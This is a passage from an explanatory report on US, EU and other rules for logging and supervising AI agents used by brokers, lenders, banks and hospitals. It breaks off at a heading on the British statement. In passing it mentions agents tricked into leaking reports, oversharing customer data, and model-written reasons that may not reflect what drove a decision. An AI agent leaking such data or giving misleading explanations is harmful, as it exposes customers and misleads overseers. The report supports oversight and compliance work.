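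Sampling final communications might therefore be enough for an agent that drafts emails from approved material, has no access to customer accounts and sends nothing without an employee's approval. It is very unlikely to be enough for an agent that places orders or changes account details, because the rule requires supervision of transactions as well as communications. A reasonable system for that agent would compare the customer's instruction, the agent's tool calls and the resulting transaction, and would block some actions until a person approved them.

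Neither FINRA nor the SEC has ruled on this directly. DLA Piper (2025), commenting on the December 2025 report, reads FINRA as expecting at least some human oversight or adapted quality-control testing when firms use generative AI. That reading would allow sampling as one part of a wider system. FINRA's newer suggestion to keep agents out of trading and payment systems would prevent the most dangerous actions, but a supervisor would still need to check which records the agents read.

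Brokers must also decide who is responsible for an agent. Rule 3110 requires them to assign a supervisor to each registered person, such as a licensed broker, but an agent can't register. Saurack reports that the bank BNY has 134 "digital employees", each with its own login and a human manager responsible for its training and quality control. A broker could use a similar arrangement to trace each entry in an activity log to an agent and the person responsible for it.

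### Customer data under Regulation S-P

Regulation S-P requires brokers and SEC-registered advisers to protect customer information whether or not it is part of a required record. The SEC strengthened it in 2024, and the changes have applied to larger firms since December 2025 and to smaller ones since June 2026. Firms must now have a programme to detect and respond to unauthorised access to customer information, and notify affected customers within 30 days of learning of it. Vendors must report a breach to the firm within 72 hours.

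Regulation S-P has no equivalent of HIPAA's minimum necessary standard. If one of a broker's AI agents sends another a full account history when the second agent needed only a balance, that alone probably doesn't violate the regulation. It becomes a problem if the extra data reaches someone with no right to it, for example when an agent draws on shared memory and includes one customer's account number in a reply to another customer.

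When that happens, the firm has a strong reason to want logs of the agents' messages. It can avoid notifying customers if a reasonable investigation finds that the data is unlikely to be used in a way that causes substantial harm or inconvenience. If it knows that someone gained access to a system but can't tell whose sensitive information they saw, it must notify everyone whose sensitive information was there, except those it can reasonably rule out. With logs showing which records passed through the shared memory, a firm might have to notify 12 customers instead of all of them.

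Saurack notes that an AI service that draws on client data may count as a service provider under the amended regulation, so before using one, firms should confirm its duties to protect data and report breaches. FINRA suggests that firms inventory the types of data their vendors can access and assess the vendors' subcontractors. For an agentic system, the inventory should include the company that hosts the model, even if the broker built the agents itself.

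## US banks, lenders and card payments: security logs and model oversight

Outside the securities business, the rules on customer data depend on what kind of company holds it. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required several federal agencies to write security standards for the financial firms they oversee, so a bank and a non-bank mortgage company that offer the same loan follow different rules. Companies with a New York licence must follow an additional set of rules, and companies that handle card payments must follow another.

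| Rule | Who must follow it | What they must log | For how long | Is an AI agent a "user"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Rule, 16 CFR 314.4 | Non-bank financial firms overseen by the Federal Trade Commission | Activity of authorised users | No period set | Probably not |
| Interagency security guidelines | Banks | Nothing explicit, but banks must consider systems that detect intrusions | No period set | No, they refer to "individuals" |
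| New York's 23 NYCRR 500.6 | Firms licensed by the state's financial regulator | Enough to reconstruct material transactions, and to detect and respond to serious cyber incidents | Five years for transactions, three for incidents | Makes little difference to this duty |
| PCI DSS, Requirement 10 | Firms that handle payment card data | Access to card data, administrators' actions and other listed events | 12 months | Not an individual user, but the standard covers software accounts |

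### Non-bank lenders

According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Safeguards Rule applies to financial institutions against which no other regulator enforces the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including mortgage companies, payday lenders and finance companies. The FTC issued the rule in 2002 and added a logging duty in *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021). The current text (eCFR, *§ 314.4 Elements*) requires institutions to have controls that "monitor and log the activity of authorized users" and detect their misuse of customer information.

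An AI agent is probably not an authorised user under the rule, which defines the term as any "employee, contractor, agent, customer, or other person" with permission to access the firm's systems or data. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts for another, and "other person" implies that everyone else on the list is a person too. The breach provisions use "agent" in the same way, because they treat a firm as knowing about a breach once a person who is its "employee, officer, or other agent" knows.

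Taken literally, that reading would stop any software from reading customer information, because the section also lets firms give access only to authorised users. It makes more sense to treat an agent's access as access by the person or company it works for. The lender would then log each agent's identifier alongside the name of the loan officer it works for, as a hospital could with its own staff.

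On this view, the rule also limits what the agents may read, because authorised users may access only the customer information they need for their duties. An income agent that opened a customer's investment history to check a salary would exceed that limit if the officer did not need the history. Regulation S-P has no such limit.

The rule sets no retention period for logs, but it requires lenders to dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to provide a product or service to that customer. There are exceptions for legal duties and legitimate business needs. The disposal duty covers information "in any format", so it also applies to payslips copied into a log. A lender that masks the copied values can keep its log of agents' activity for longer without keeping the payslips.

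Logs could also show that a lender does not need to report a breach. A lender must notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has acquired unencrypted information on at least 500 consumers without authorisation. The rule presumes that unauthorised access led to acquisition unless the lender has reliable evidence otherwise. If an agent put a file of 600 applications in the wrong shared folder, a complete access log might show that nobody had opened it.

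### Banks

Banks follow parallel guidelines issued in 2001 by their federal regulators: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidelines list security measures, and each bank must adopt those it finds appropriate. The list includes access controls that admit only "authorized individuals" and monitoring that detects attacks and intrusions. It does not include a log of what authorised staff do.

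A payday lender has a more explicit logging duty than a large national bank. The difference is smaller in practice because examiners regularly visit banks and ask for logs, whereas the FTC usually investigates a lender only after something has gone wrong.

In their joint 2021 guidance on authentication, the regulators included service accounts and applications among the users whose access banks should control. That makes "user" broader than "individual" in the guidelines. The guidance isn't binding, but it gives a bank a good reason to set up a separate account for each agent.

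### New York

New York's Department of Financial Services applies its cybersecurity regulation to the companies it licenses, including state-chartered banks, insurers and many non-bank lenders. Section 500.6, the audit-trail rule, requires all but the smallest of these companies to keep two kinds of record, to the extent their risk assessments call for them.

The five-year records must allow the firm to reconstruct material financial transactions. They would probably cover the payout of a large loan, including any agent's instruction to release the money. But no money moves when a lender refuses a loan, so this rule offers little help to a rejected applicant who wants to know what the agents did.

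The three-year records are audit trails for detecting and responding to cyber incidents that could materially harm the firm's normal operations. An attack that tricked the credit-file agent into sending out thousands of reports could be such an incident, but an unneeded payslip in a message between two of the lender's own agents would not be. A firm could therefore comply and still have no record of most of the oversharing that AgentLeak measured.

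Whether an agent is a user doesn't matter much under section 500.6, which applies to systems, but it does matter under section 500.14, which requires firms to monitor authorised users. Section 500.14 relies on a definition similar to the FTC's. Amendments in 2023 refer separately to "authorized user" accounts and "service" accounts, which suggests that the department regards software accounts as different from user accounts.

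The department's October 2024 letter on AI and cybersecurity included advice to monitor AI tools for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract personal data. In another letter a year later, the department advised firms to consider contract terms on how vendors use AI and whether they may train models on the firm's data. The department did not ask firms in either letter to log messages between agents.

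### Card payments

PCI DSS is a security standard for payment card data, written by a council that the card companies founded. It binds merchants, lenders and hospitals mainly through their contracts with banks and card companies. The lender in the earlier example must follow it because customers pay the application fee by card.

Requirement 10 is the most detailed of these logging rules. Firms must log each user's access to card data, everything administrators do, failed access attempts, and any stop or pause in logging. Each entry must record the user, the type of event, the time, the origin, whether the action succeeded, and the data or system affected. Firms must protect the logs from alteration, review the most important ones daily with automated tools, and keep them for 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available.

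An agent runs under what the standard calls an application or system account, not as an "individual user", and the standard restricts those accounts too. Requirement 10's stated objective is to capture all activity affecting card data. A firm that logged its clerks' access to card numbers but not its agents' would struggle to meet that objective.

A channel-level audit can violate other parts of the standard. Firms must make card numbers unreadable wherever they store them, including in logs, and may not keep the security code after a payment is authorised. If the coordinating agent's messages contain the card number and the lender archives them in full, the archive violates the standard. The easiest way to keep the number away from the agents is to have a payment company collect it and return a token, a substitute value that confirms the payment but is useless to a thief.

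In September 2025 the council published principles for AI in payment environments. The principles, which don't amend the standard, recommend giving AI systems as little access as possible and logging enough to audit their prompts and, where possible, their reasoning. The logging recommendation goes further than Requirement 10, which covers access and other security events but not why a system acted.

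### Model risk guidance no longer reaches agents

Security logs show who accessed data, but a bank also needs to know whether its software makes good decisions. For 15 years the main US guidance on that question was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. It asked banks to assign people who had not built a model to check its logic, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. For a credit score, that comparison would show whether customers with low scores defaulted more often.

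On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it. The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as *SR 26-2* (2026), still covers model validation and monitoring but excludes AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and so "are not within the scope of this guidance". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

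The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. A conventional credit score still fits that definition, but the exclusion leaves out the agent that collects the inputs for the score, even though the agent's mistakes can change the result.

If the income agent regularly overlooks overtime pay, the bank could validate its scoring model thoroughly and still turn down people who could afford their loans. Comparing predictions with outcomes wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

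Banks still have to supervise agents despite the exclusion. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the guidance as leaving these tools subject to the general expectations for banks' risk management and governance. The footnote that contains the exclusion also tells banks to let their own risk management guide the controls for any system the guidance doesn't cover, as quoted in *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI.

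The new guidance is mild even for conventional models. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC says in its bulletin that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies also said they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

### What bank examiners now ask about agents

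Examiners began asking banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. They were doing so in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, state attorneys general warned Congress about AI's threat to the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which had excluded AI agents from their guidance throughout the year.

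The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework on AI for its own examiners. It covers generative AI and agents, and its 16 components include privacy, vendors, testing, and documentation and auditability.

Under the OCC (2026) framework, stronger controls may be appropriate for uses with worse potential consequences, however sophisticated the technology is. In the framework's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. For the lender, this suggests paying more attention to an agent that can approve a loan than to one that drafts the loan letter.

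Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises several of the suggestions relevant to auditors. A bank may document which data and systems an agent is permitted to access, what the agent can do and who can start it. The bank may also consider the data that a system creates in prompts, outputs and logs, and apply data minimisation to each use. An auditor could compare a list of permitted data with the agents' tool calls, as AgentLeak did with messages.

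The OCC's framework uses "may" and "could" throughout because it imposes no duties. It sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A national bank would still be unwise to ignore the questions its examiner is likely to ask. The framework doesn't direct examiners from the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, because the OCC issued it alone.

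Regulators' interest has kept growing. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with regulators' efforts to contain AI risks. On 7 December, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that regulators were examining banks' policies on liability for agents, including whether those policies are fair.

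### Explaining why an applicant was refused

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people a right to know why a bank or non-bank lender refused them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't simply cite its internal policies or a low score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

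When several agents handle an application, the reason in the letter can easily be wrong. Suppose an applicant earns $5,200 a month, including $1,400 in overtime, and pays $1,710 a month towards debts. The income agent leaves out the overtime because it appears on only one payslip, and reports an income of $3,800. The coordinating agent calculates that debts take 45% of income, above the lender's limit of 40%. The letter agent receives only that ratio and writes that the applicant's debts are too high.

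With the overtime included, the ratio would have been 33%. The real problem was that the lender couldn't verify part of the applicant's income, which the applicant might have fixed by sending two more payslips. A security log of the same events would show nothing unusual.

| Step | Security log | What an explanation also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Income agent reads the payslips | Agent, customer, files, time | Income found, overtime left out, and why |
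| Coordinating agent calculates the ratio | Agent, tool, time | The income and debts it used, and the limit |
| Letter agent drafts the refusal | Agent, new file, time | The reasons it received and any it changed |
| Loan officer signs | Officer, file, time | The summary and documents the officer read |

What the officer read matters under Regulation B. Under its commentary, when a decision depends on a person's judgement, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the decision-maker actually reviewed. If the officer read only the coordinating agent's summary, the lender needs to know what that summary contained.

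Regulation B comes close to requiring lenders to keep the agents' reports. For 25 months after notifying a consumer of its decision, a lender must keep the application and any other "written or recorded information used in evaluating" it. The income agent's report seems to fit that description, since the coordinating agent based its calculation on it. The argument for keeping the report is stronger than under the brokers' record-keeping rule, because Regulation B doesn't require the report to be a "communication". The 25-month period is slightly longer than the Safeguards Rule's two-year limit, but that limit doesn't apply when the law requires a lender to keep records longer.

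The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, said in 2022 and 2023 that lenders must give accurate and specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It also warned them against picking the closest reason from a sample form. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its older guidance, and it seems to have published nothing on agents in credit decisions in 2025 or 2026. The duty to give reasons doesn't depend on that guidance because it is in the Act and the regulation.

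Asking the letter agent to explain the decision afterwards would not be enough, because it would probably produce a plausible answer from whatever was in the file, which might not be what determined the outcome. In *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, FINOS, a financial industry group for open-source software, suggests tiers of evidence, including one in which agents write and log their reasoning before each tool call. It reserves the most comprehensive tier for uses such as high-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems.

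Reasoning written before a call can't have been invented to fit the result. But FINOS warns that the record may be incomplete if the model's provider hides some of the reasoning, and a model's written reasons don't always match what drove its output. A lender gets firmer evidence if agents collect the figures and a fixed rule applies the limit. The lender can then repeat the calculation with the overtime included and see whether the decision changes. If a language model makes the decision, the lender also needs the model version and full prompt to attempt the same test, and the model may still give a different answer the second time.

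A full record for every task would be expensive. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) proposes a case file only where a model's output changes a consequential step from the ordinary process. The income agent's report would need a case file, but a change to the letter's layout would not. The article also allows redaction and structured summaries, as long as a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. For instance, the lender could omit the applicant's card number, which played no part in the decision.

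Some information is better kept out of the decision. The Act bars lenders from discriminating on grounds including religion. If the income agent passes on transactions that include church donations, the lender may later have to show that the donations didn't influence the refusal. The lender can show this much more easily if the record shows that the agent sent only a monthly income figure.

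## The European Union: automatic logs, data protection and digital resilience

In the United States, what a hospital or lender must log depends mostly on its industry and regulator. The European Union also has industry rules, but two of its laws apply to both hospitals and lenders. The AI Act of 2024 will require some AI systems to record events automatically, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers nearly everything an organisation does with personal data. For now, organisations have to use the GDPR and industry rules to work out what to record about their agents.

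### The AI Act's logging duties

The duties cover "high-risk" systems, a category based mainly on a system's purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, so a lender could not comply by having staff write up what its AI agents did.

Article 12 concerns what the software can do. Article 19 requires providers, which develop a system or have it developed under their own name, to keep the logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, which use a system. A bank that builds and uses its own lending agents is both. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Six months is short for lending, because someone refused a loan in January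 might not bring a claim until September. A lender that deleted its logs in July would have to explain why six months suited the system's purpose.

Financial institutions that follow EU rules on internal governance must keep these logs as part of the documentation those rules require, so a bank does not need a second archive. Because the Act does not specify whether the six-month minimum still applies to these institutions, a careful bank would keep the logs for at least that long.

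Article 12, as reproduced in activemind.legal's *Article 12*, requires the recorded events to serve three purposes. They must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider to monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer to monitor it in use.

The Act specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must identify the database searched and the people who verified the match. *Record-Keeping*, BAUER GROUP's compliance documentation, wrongly presents that list as the minimum for every high-risk system. A lender that relied on it would record who reviewed each decision but could omit the reports the decision was based on.

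### Which medical and financial uses are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment.

| Use | High-risk? | Logging duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a person's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the Act exempts it from the credit category | – |
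| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding eligibility for public health services, by or for a public authority | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic or treatment software that needs an outside assessment as a medical device | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Approving a treatment claim for a private insurer | Probably not | – |
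| Booking appointments or sending hospital bills | Usually not | – |

Many medical AI products fall into the device category, because software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside assessment under the EU's device rules. But an agent that gathers a patient's history for an insurer may handle as much health data without being high-risk. The Act's categories depend more on the harm a wrong result could do than on the amount of data involved.

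A listed system is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for an assessment. A lender might argue that this covers an agent that only reads payslips. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's economic situation. It is also hard to justify treating the payslip agent separately if it is part of a system that judges creditworthiness. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment and show it to the authorities on request.

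### When the duties apply

The duties for uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for medical devices and other products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* (2026), a vendor's guide, lists credit scoring among the deferred uses and warns that little changed apart from the deadline.

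Some high-risk systems may never have to comply. If a system was already on the market or in use before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Later units of the same type and model are treated as having the same date as the first unit. For example, if a vendor sells its first copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027, a lender could buy an identical copy in 2029 and neither would take on the logging duties.

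That exemption is less useful for agents than for conventional software, because firms often replace an agent's model or add new tools. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", broadly one that the provider did not plan for and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Replacing the model would not always count as a substantial modification, but the provider would need records of the old design to show that it didn't. Systems intended for public authorities, which can include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed.

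The rules for medical devices may still change. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it may then limit duties under the AI Act, including those in Articles 12 and 19. It can't limit Article 26 this way, so a hospital would still have to keep whatever logs the device produced. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act's product list where most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly.

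### Are messages between agents "events"?

The Act doesn't define "event". In the earlier lending example, the mistake about overtime pay was in the income agent's report to the coordinating agent. If such mistakes were common, they would threaten the fundamental rights the Act protects, and a log without such reports could not fully serve the first purpose in Article 12.

However, the article requires only a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and only the logging of events relevant to the article's three aims. A message asking another agent to reformat a date is hardly relevant. Recording an event is also different from storing the full text of a message. The article probably requires a high-risk system to log messages that can affect its result, but allows an entry to contain the sender, recipient, time and important values instead of the whole message.

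*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that Article 12 requires more than the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation or poor oversight. The paper is about handovers between people and AI, but the same failures can occur when one agent delegates to another.

A more technical interpretation leads to a similar result. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends an "inference log" that records each time a model produces an output. If the log also included the outputs, it would capture nearly all messages between agents, because one agent's output becomes the next agent's input.

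The Commission does not appear to have settled the question. The 2026 regulation extends the Commission's required guidelines on high-risk systems to cover deployers' duties as well as Article 12, but sets no date for that part. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the draft ISO/IEC 24970 proposes a common way to describe logged events. Neither mentions messages between agents in its title or stated scope. A provider that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. Outsiders may have trouble following the drafting, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request in November for more openness.

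The 2026 regulation mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The list affects which bodies may assess agents but not what the agents must log.

Providers and deployers must keep only the logs under their control, which may not include a vendor's. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and components that specifies the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A bank that builds a credit system around a vendor's agent could therefore ask for that agent's logs. The 2026 changes allow fines if the parties neglect the duty to have such an agreement. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models are exempt.

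### Why the GDPR reaches internal messages

The GDPR applies to "processing", which includes retrieving, consulting, using and disclosing personal data. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), from the EDPB, the board that brings together the EU's data protection authorities, lists storage and retrieval among the operations covered. The guidelines concern training data, but the definition is the same for agents, so an agent that reads a person's record is processing personal data even if it discloses nothing. HIPAA's duties often depend on whether data leaves the organisation, but the GDPR's main principles apply either way, and its data minimisation rule has no exception for treatment.

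Article 25 requires organisations to build data minimisation into their systems. By default, a system may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose, and that limit covers how far organisations process the data, how long they store it and who can access it. Health data has extra protection, and organisations may process it only on one of a short list of grounds.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), applies data minimisation to each step of an agent's work as well as to the task as a whole. In its example of a system that replies to emails automatically, the grammar check does not need the recipient's name, while the sending step needs the name but does not need to analyse the text. On this approach, a booking agent that receives a full medical chart has too much data, even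 if another agent in the same hospital needs the chart.

A hospital could object that the GDPR limits data by purpose, not by software component. If the purpose is "arranging a scan", the chart may be necessary, and the law doesn't define each component as a separate purpose. The wording of the minimisation principle gives this objection some support. Article 25 weakens it, because a default limit on access makes little sense if every agent may see whatever any agent needs. But the Spanish guidance isn't binding, and an unneeded field that AgentLeak counted isn't necessarily a breach of the GDPR.

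The AEPD also calls an agent's requests to internet services "partial outputs", because they can send personal data outside the organisation without the user or the organisation noticing. It suggests filtering data between steps and checking the contents of each tool call. It recommends that organisations unsure where to begin imagine a human assistant or an outside agency doing the same work. For example, a hospital that would not give its patients' charts to a travel agency should not let an agent send them to a booking service.

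### Showing what the agents did

The GDPR requires an organisation to demonstrate that it complies, a principle known as accountability, and to have security suited to the risk. Neither duty expressly requires a log of every action. The "records of processing activities" required by Article 30 are a catalogue of what the organisation does with data, not a log of each action. They list purposes, types of data, recipients and, where possible, deletion periods. An entry for "assessing loan applications" could be accurate without showing what the income agent sent on a particular day.

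The AEPD tells organisations to update this catalogue when agents take over existing work, because agents may share data with new recipients or store it for longer. It also expects them to document how data flows through the system and which outside companies are involved at each point. An auditor can then compare the documented flows with the agents' actual messages.

Security is a stronger basis for requiring logs, especially in hospitals. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, held that Finland had failed to protect the private life of a nurse with HIV who suspected colleagues of reading her hospital record. The hospital could check only the five most recent times the record was viewed, and could see which department had viewed it but not which person. If all of a hospital's agents shared one account, its logs would similarly fail to show which agent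 had viewed a record.

Organisations must also check the logs they keep. In 2019 the Dutch data protection authority fined the Haga hospital in The Hague €460,000 after dozens of staff looked at a well-known patient's record without good reason. The authority found that the hospital did not check its access logs regularly enough and lacked adequate login security. A court later reduced the fine to €350,000.

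In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, *Pankki S*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer was entitled to know when staff had consulted his data and for what purposes, but not generally to know the employees' names. The same reasoning should cover consultations by a bank's AI agents, so a bank could be unable to answer a customer's request properly if its log omits the purpose of each search.

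People can also ask for an explanation of a fully automated credit decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, clear enough for her to understand which of her data had been used and how. To explain a decision by several agents in this way, a lender would need to know what each agent passed on. The right is less certain when a loan officer genuinely reviews the application, but the Court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

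When an outside company processes data for an organisation, the GDPR requires their contract to oblige the company to allow audits and supply the information needed to show compliance. The company's subcontractors must accept the same data protection obligations. A European hospital therefore has a right to audit its vendor's agent, although the GDPR doesn't specify that the vendor must keep every message.

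An organisation must normally report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must document every breach, including those it need not report. As under HIPAA, logs of what an agent sent can help show that the risk was low.

### Why the GDPR also limits logs

A log that contains patients' or customers' details is itself personal data, so data minimisation and limits on storage time apply to it. The AEPD describes logs as a safeguard but also a risk, because a breach can expose them and an organisation can misuse them to watch its staff.

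In its guidance, the AEPD warns particularly about components that several systems share. If a hospital uses one language model for billing, appointments and clinical notes, the model's log can collect data about the same patient from all three. The AEPD therefore recommends that a shared component record only the source and type of each request. If the hospital needs the content, it should keep it in a separate log for each activity.

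That advice may seem to conflict with other parts of the same guidance, where the AEPD wants evidence of which data the agents processed in "intermediate phases" and suggests recording inputs, intermediate traffic and random settings so that an organisation can repeat a decision. The hospital can follow both recommendations if it keeps detailed records only in the log for the relevant activity, replaces names with codes and deletes entries on a schedule. Designs that keep personal data out of the log, discussed later, would reduce the conflict further.

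The AI Act does not override these limits. The 2026 regulation restates that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as detecting bias. Once Article 12 applies, it will give organisations a legal reason to store the events it requires, but not whole charts when a list of fields would do. Until then, a lender that logs its agents' messages needs another legal basis. The AEPD accepts legitimate interest as a basis for security measures that are necessary and proportionate.

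### What other data protection authorities have said

The AEPD published guidance on agents in February 2026. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a newsletter for privacy professionals, describes the AEPD as the first European data protection authority to publish such elaborate guidance on the subject. The EDPB had published an expert's report on privacy risks in language models in April 2025, which covered agents but did not represent the board's official position.

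Ireland's Data Protection Commission matters because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. In its *statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), published on 4 December, the authority said it had discussed these subjects with several global companies in recent weeks. It focuses on the companies that supply the technology, whose choices about memory and logging affect the hospitals and banks that buy it. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which the authority published in September, reviews its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 and includes chapters on documentation and data minimisation.

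### Financial firms under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It is meant to keep financial firms running through cyberattacks and technical failures. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and payment companies, among others, but often does not cover consumer lenders that are not banks.

Article 12 of a supplementary regulation, 2024/1774, sets out the detailed logging rule. Each firm must decide which events to log, how long to keep the entries and how to secure them. It must log events related to access control, system changes, computer operations and network traffic. It must also protect its logs from tampering and deletion, detect logging failures and synchronise its systems' clocks. Small firms under DORA's simplified regime have lighter duties.

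Messages between agents could count as system activity, but the rule doesn't name them. It is meant to detect anomalies, so, like New York's rule on cyber incidents, it gives a bank more reason to log signs of an attack than ordinary oversharing. A bank's network logs also may not contain what it needs, because two agents running in the same program may exchange messages without creating any network traffic, and encrypted traffic to an outside model may show only that a connection took place.

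DORA's access rules also help auditors. Firms must grant access according to need, limit shared accounts and be able to identify the users behind actions in their systems. Giving agents separate accounts would fit those rules.

When a vendor supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank and its regulators rights to inspect and audit the vendor. A bank whose loan decisions depend on a vendor's agent should use those rights to agree in advance on which logs the vendor keeps.

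### Tracing payments

Payment companies and banks have a more specific duty. Since September 2019, Article 29 of a 2018 regulation on secure payments has required them to make payment services traceable, so that they can find out afterwards about "all events relevant to the electronic transaction". This covers every stage of the transaction, including dealings with customers, merchants and other payment providers. Each communication session must have a unique identifier, detailed transaction logs and synchronised timestamps.

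Suppose a customer asks a bank's agents to pay a €90 electricity bill. One agent reads the bill, another selects the account, and a third sends the payment. If the first misreads the amount as €900, the message containing that figure is an event relevant to the transaction. The argument for keeping the message is stronger than under DORA, because the purpose of the rule is to reconstruct the payment. A message about the customer's unrelated spending would not help to reconstruct it.

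If a customer denies approving a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded the transaction correctly. A log showing that an agent sent the payment would not by itself prove that the customer agreed to it. The bank would also need records of the customer's authentication and of the amount and recipient the customer approved. EU lawmakers reached a provisional agreement on new payment legislation in November 2025, but the 2018 rule still applies.

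### Health records and the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation, which entered into force on 26 March 2025, will require makers of electronic health record systems to include a standard logging component. For each access, or group of accesses, the component must record the health care provider and the individuals who accessed the data, the categories of data, the time of access and the data's origin. The system must also provide tools for reviewing the log or connect to software that provides them.

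| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | The regulation in general, but not most duties for record systems |
| 26 March 2029 | Logging and patients' rights for patient summaries and electronic prescriptions |
| 26 March 2031 | The same for medical images, test results and discharge reports |

These logs will be more useful to patients than those under HIPAA, where the proposal for an access report failed. Patients will have a right to see who accessed their data through the official access services for health professionals, when they did so and which data they saw. This information must be free and remain available for at least three years after each access. Member states may restrict this right in exceptional cases, for instance to protect a health professional.

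The regulation is written as if a person opens the record. If an agent searches it for a doctor, the log could name the doctor, who never saw the search, or show only a technical account that means nothing to the patient. A hospital could avoid both problems by recording the agent and the doctor together. Even then, the log would not show where the agent sent the data next, which is also true of certified record software in the United States.

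## Britain, Singapore and Dubai: supervisors that address agents directly

Most of the binding rules described so far predate the common use of AI agents. Regulators in Britain, Singapore and Dubai have since published documents that explicitly address agents. None of the documents in the table creates a new legal duty, so their practical force depends on the older rules.

| Publication | Legal force | What a firm should be able to show |
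|---|---|---|
| UK Financial Conduct Authority's statement on agents, November 2026 | Adds no rules, but explains how binding ones apply | That it understands its systems' autonomy, risks and controls |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore's proposed guidelines on AI risk, November 2025 | Not binding, but can affect how the authority rates a firm's risk | An inventory of its AI, with risk assessments, tests and monitoring |
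| Singapore government's framework for agentic AI, January 2026 | Voluntary | Which agent acted, and who is responsible for it |
| Dubai Financial Services Authority's paper, late 2026 | None | Nothing, because it sets no requirements |

### The British statement on agents

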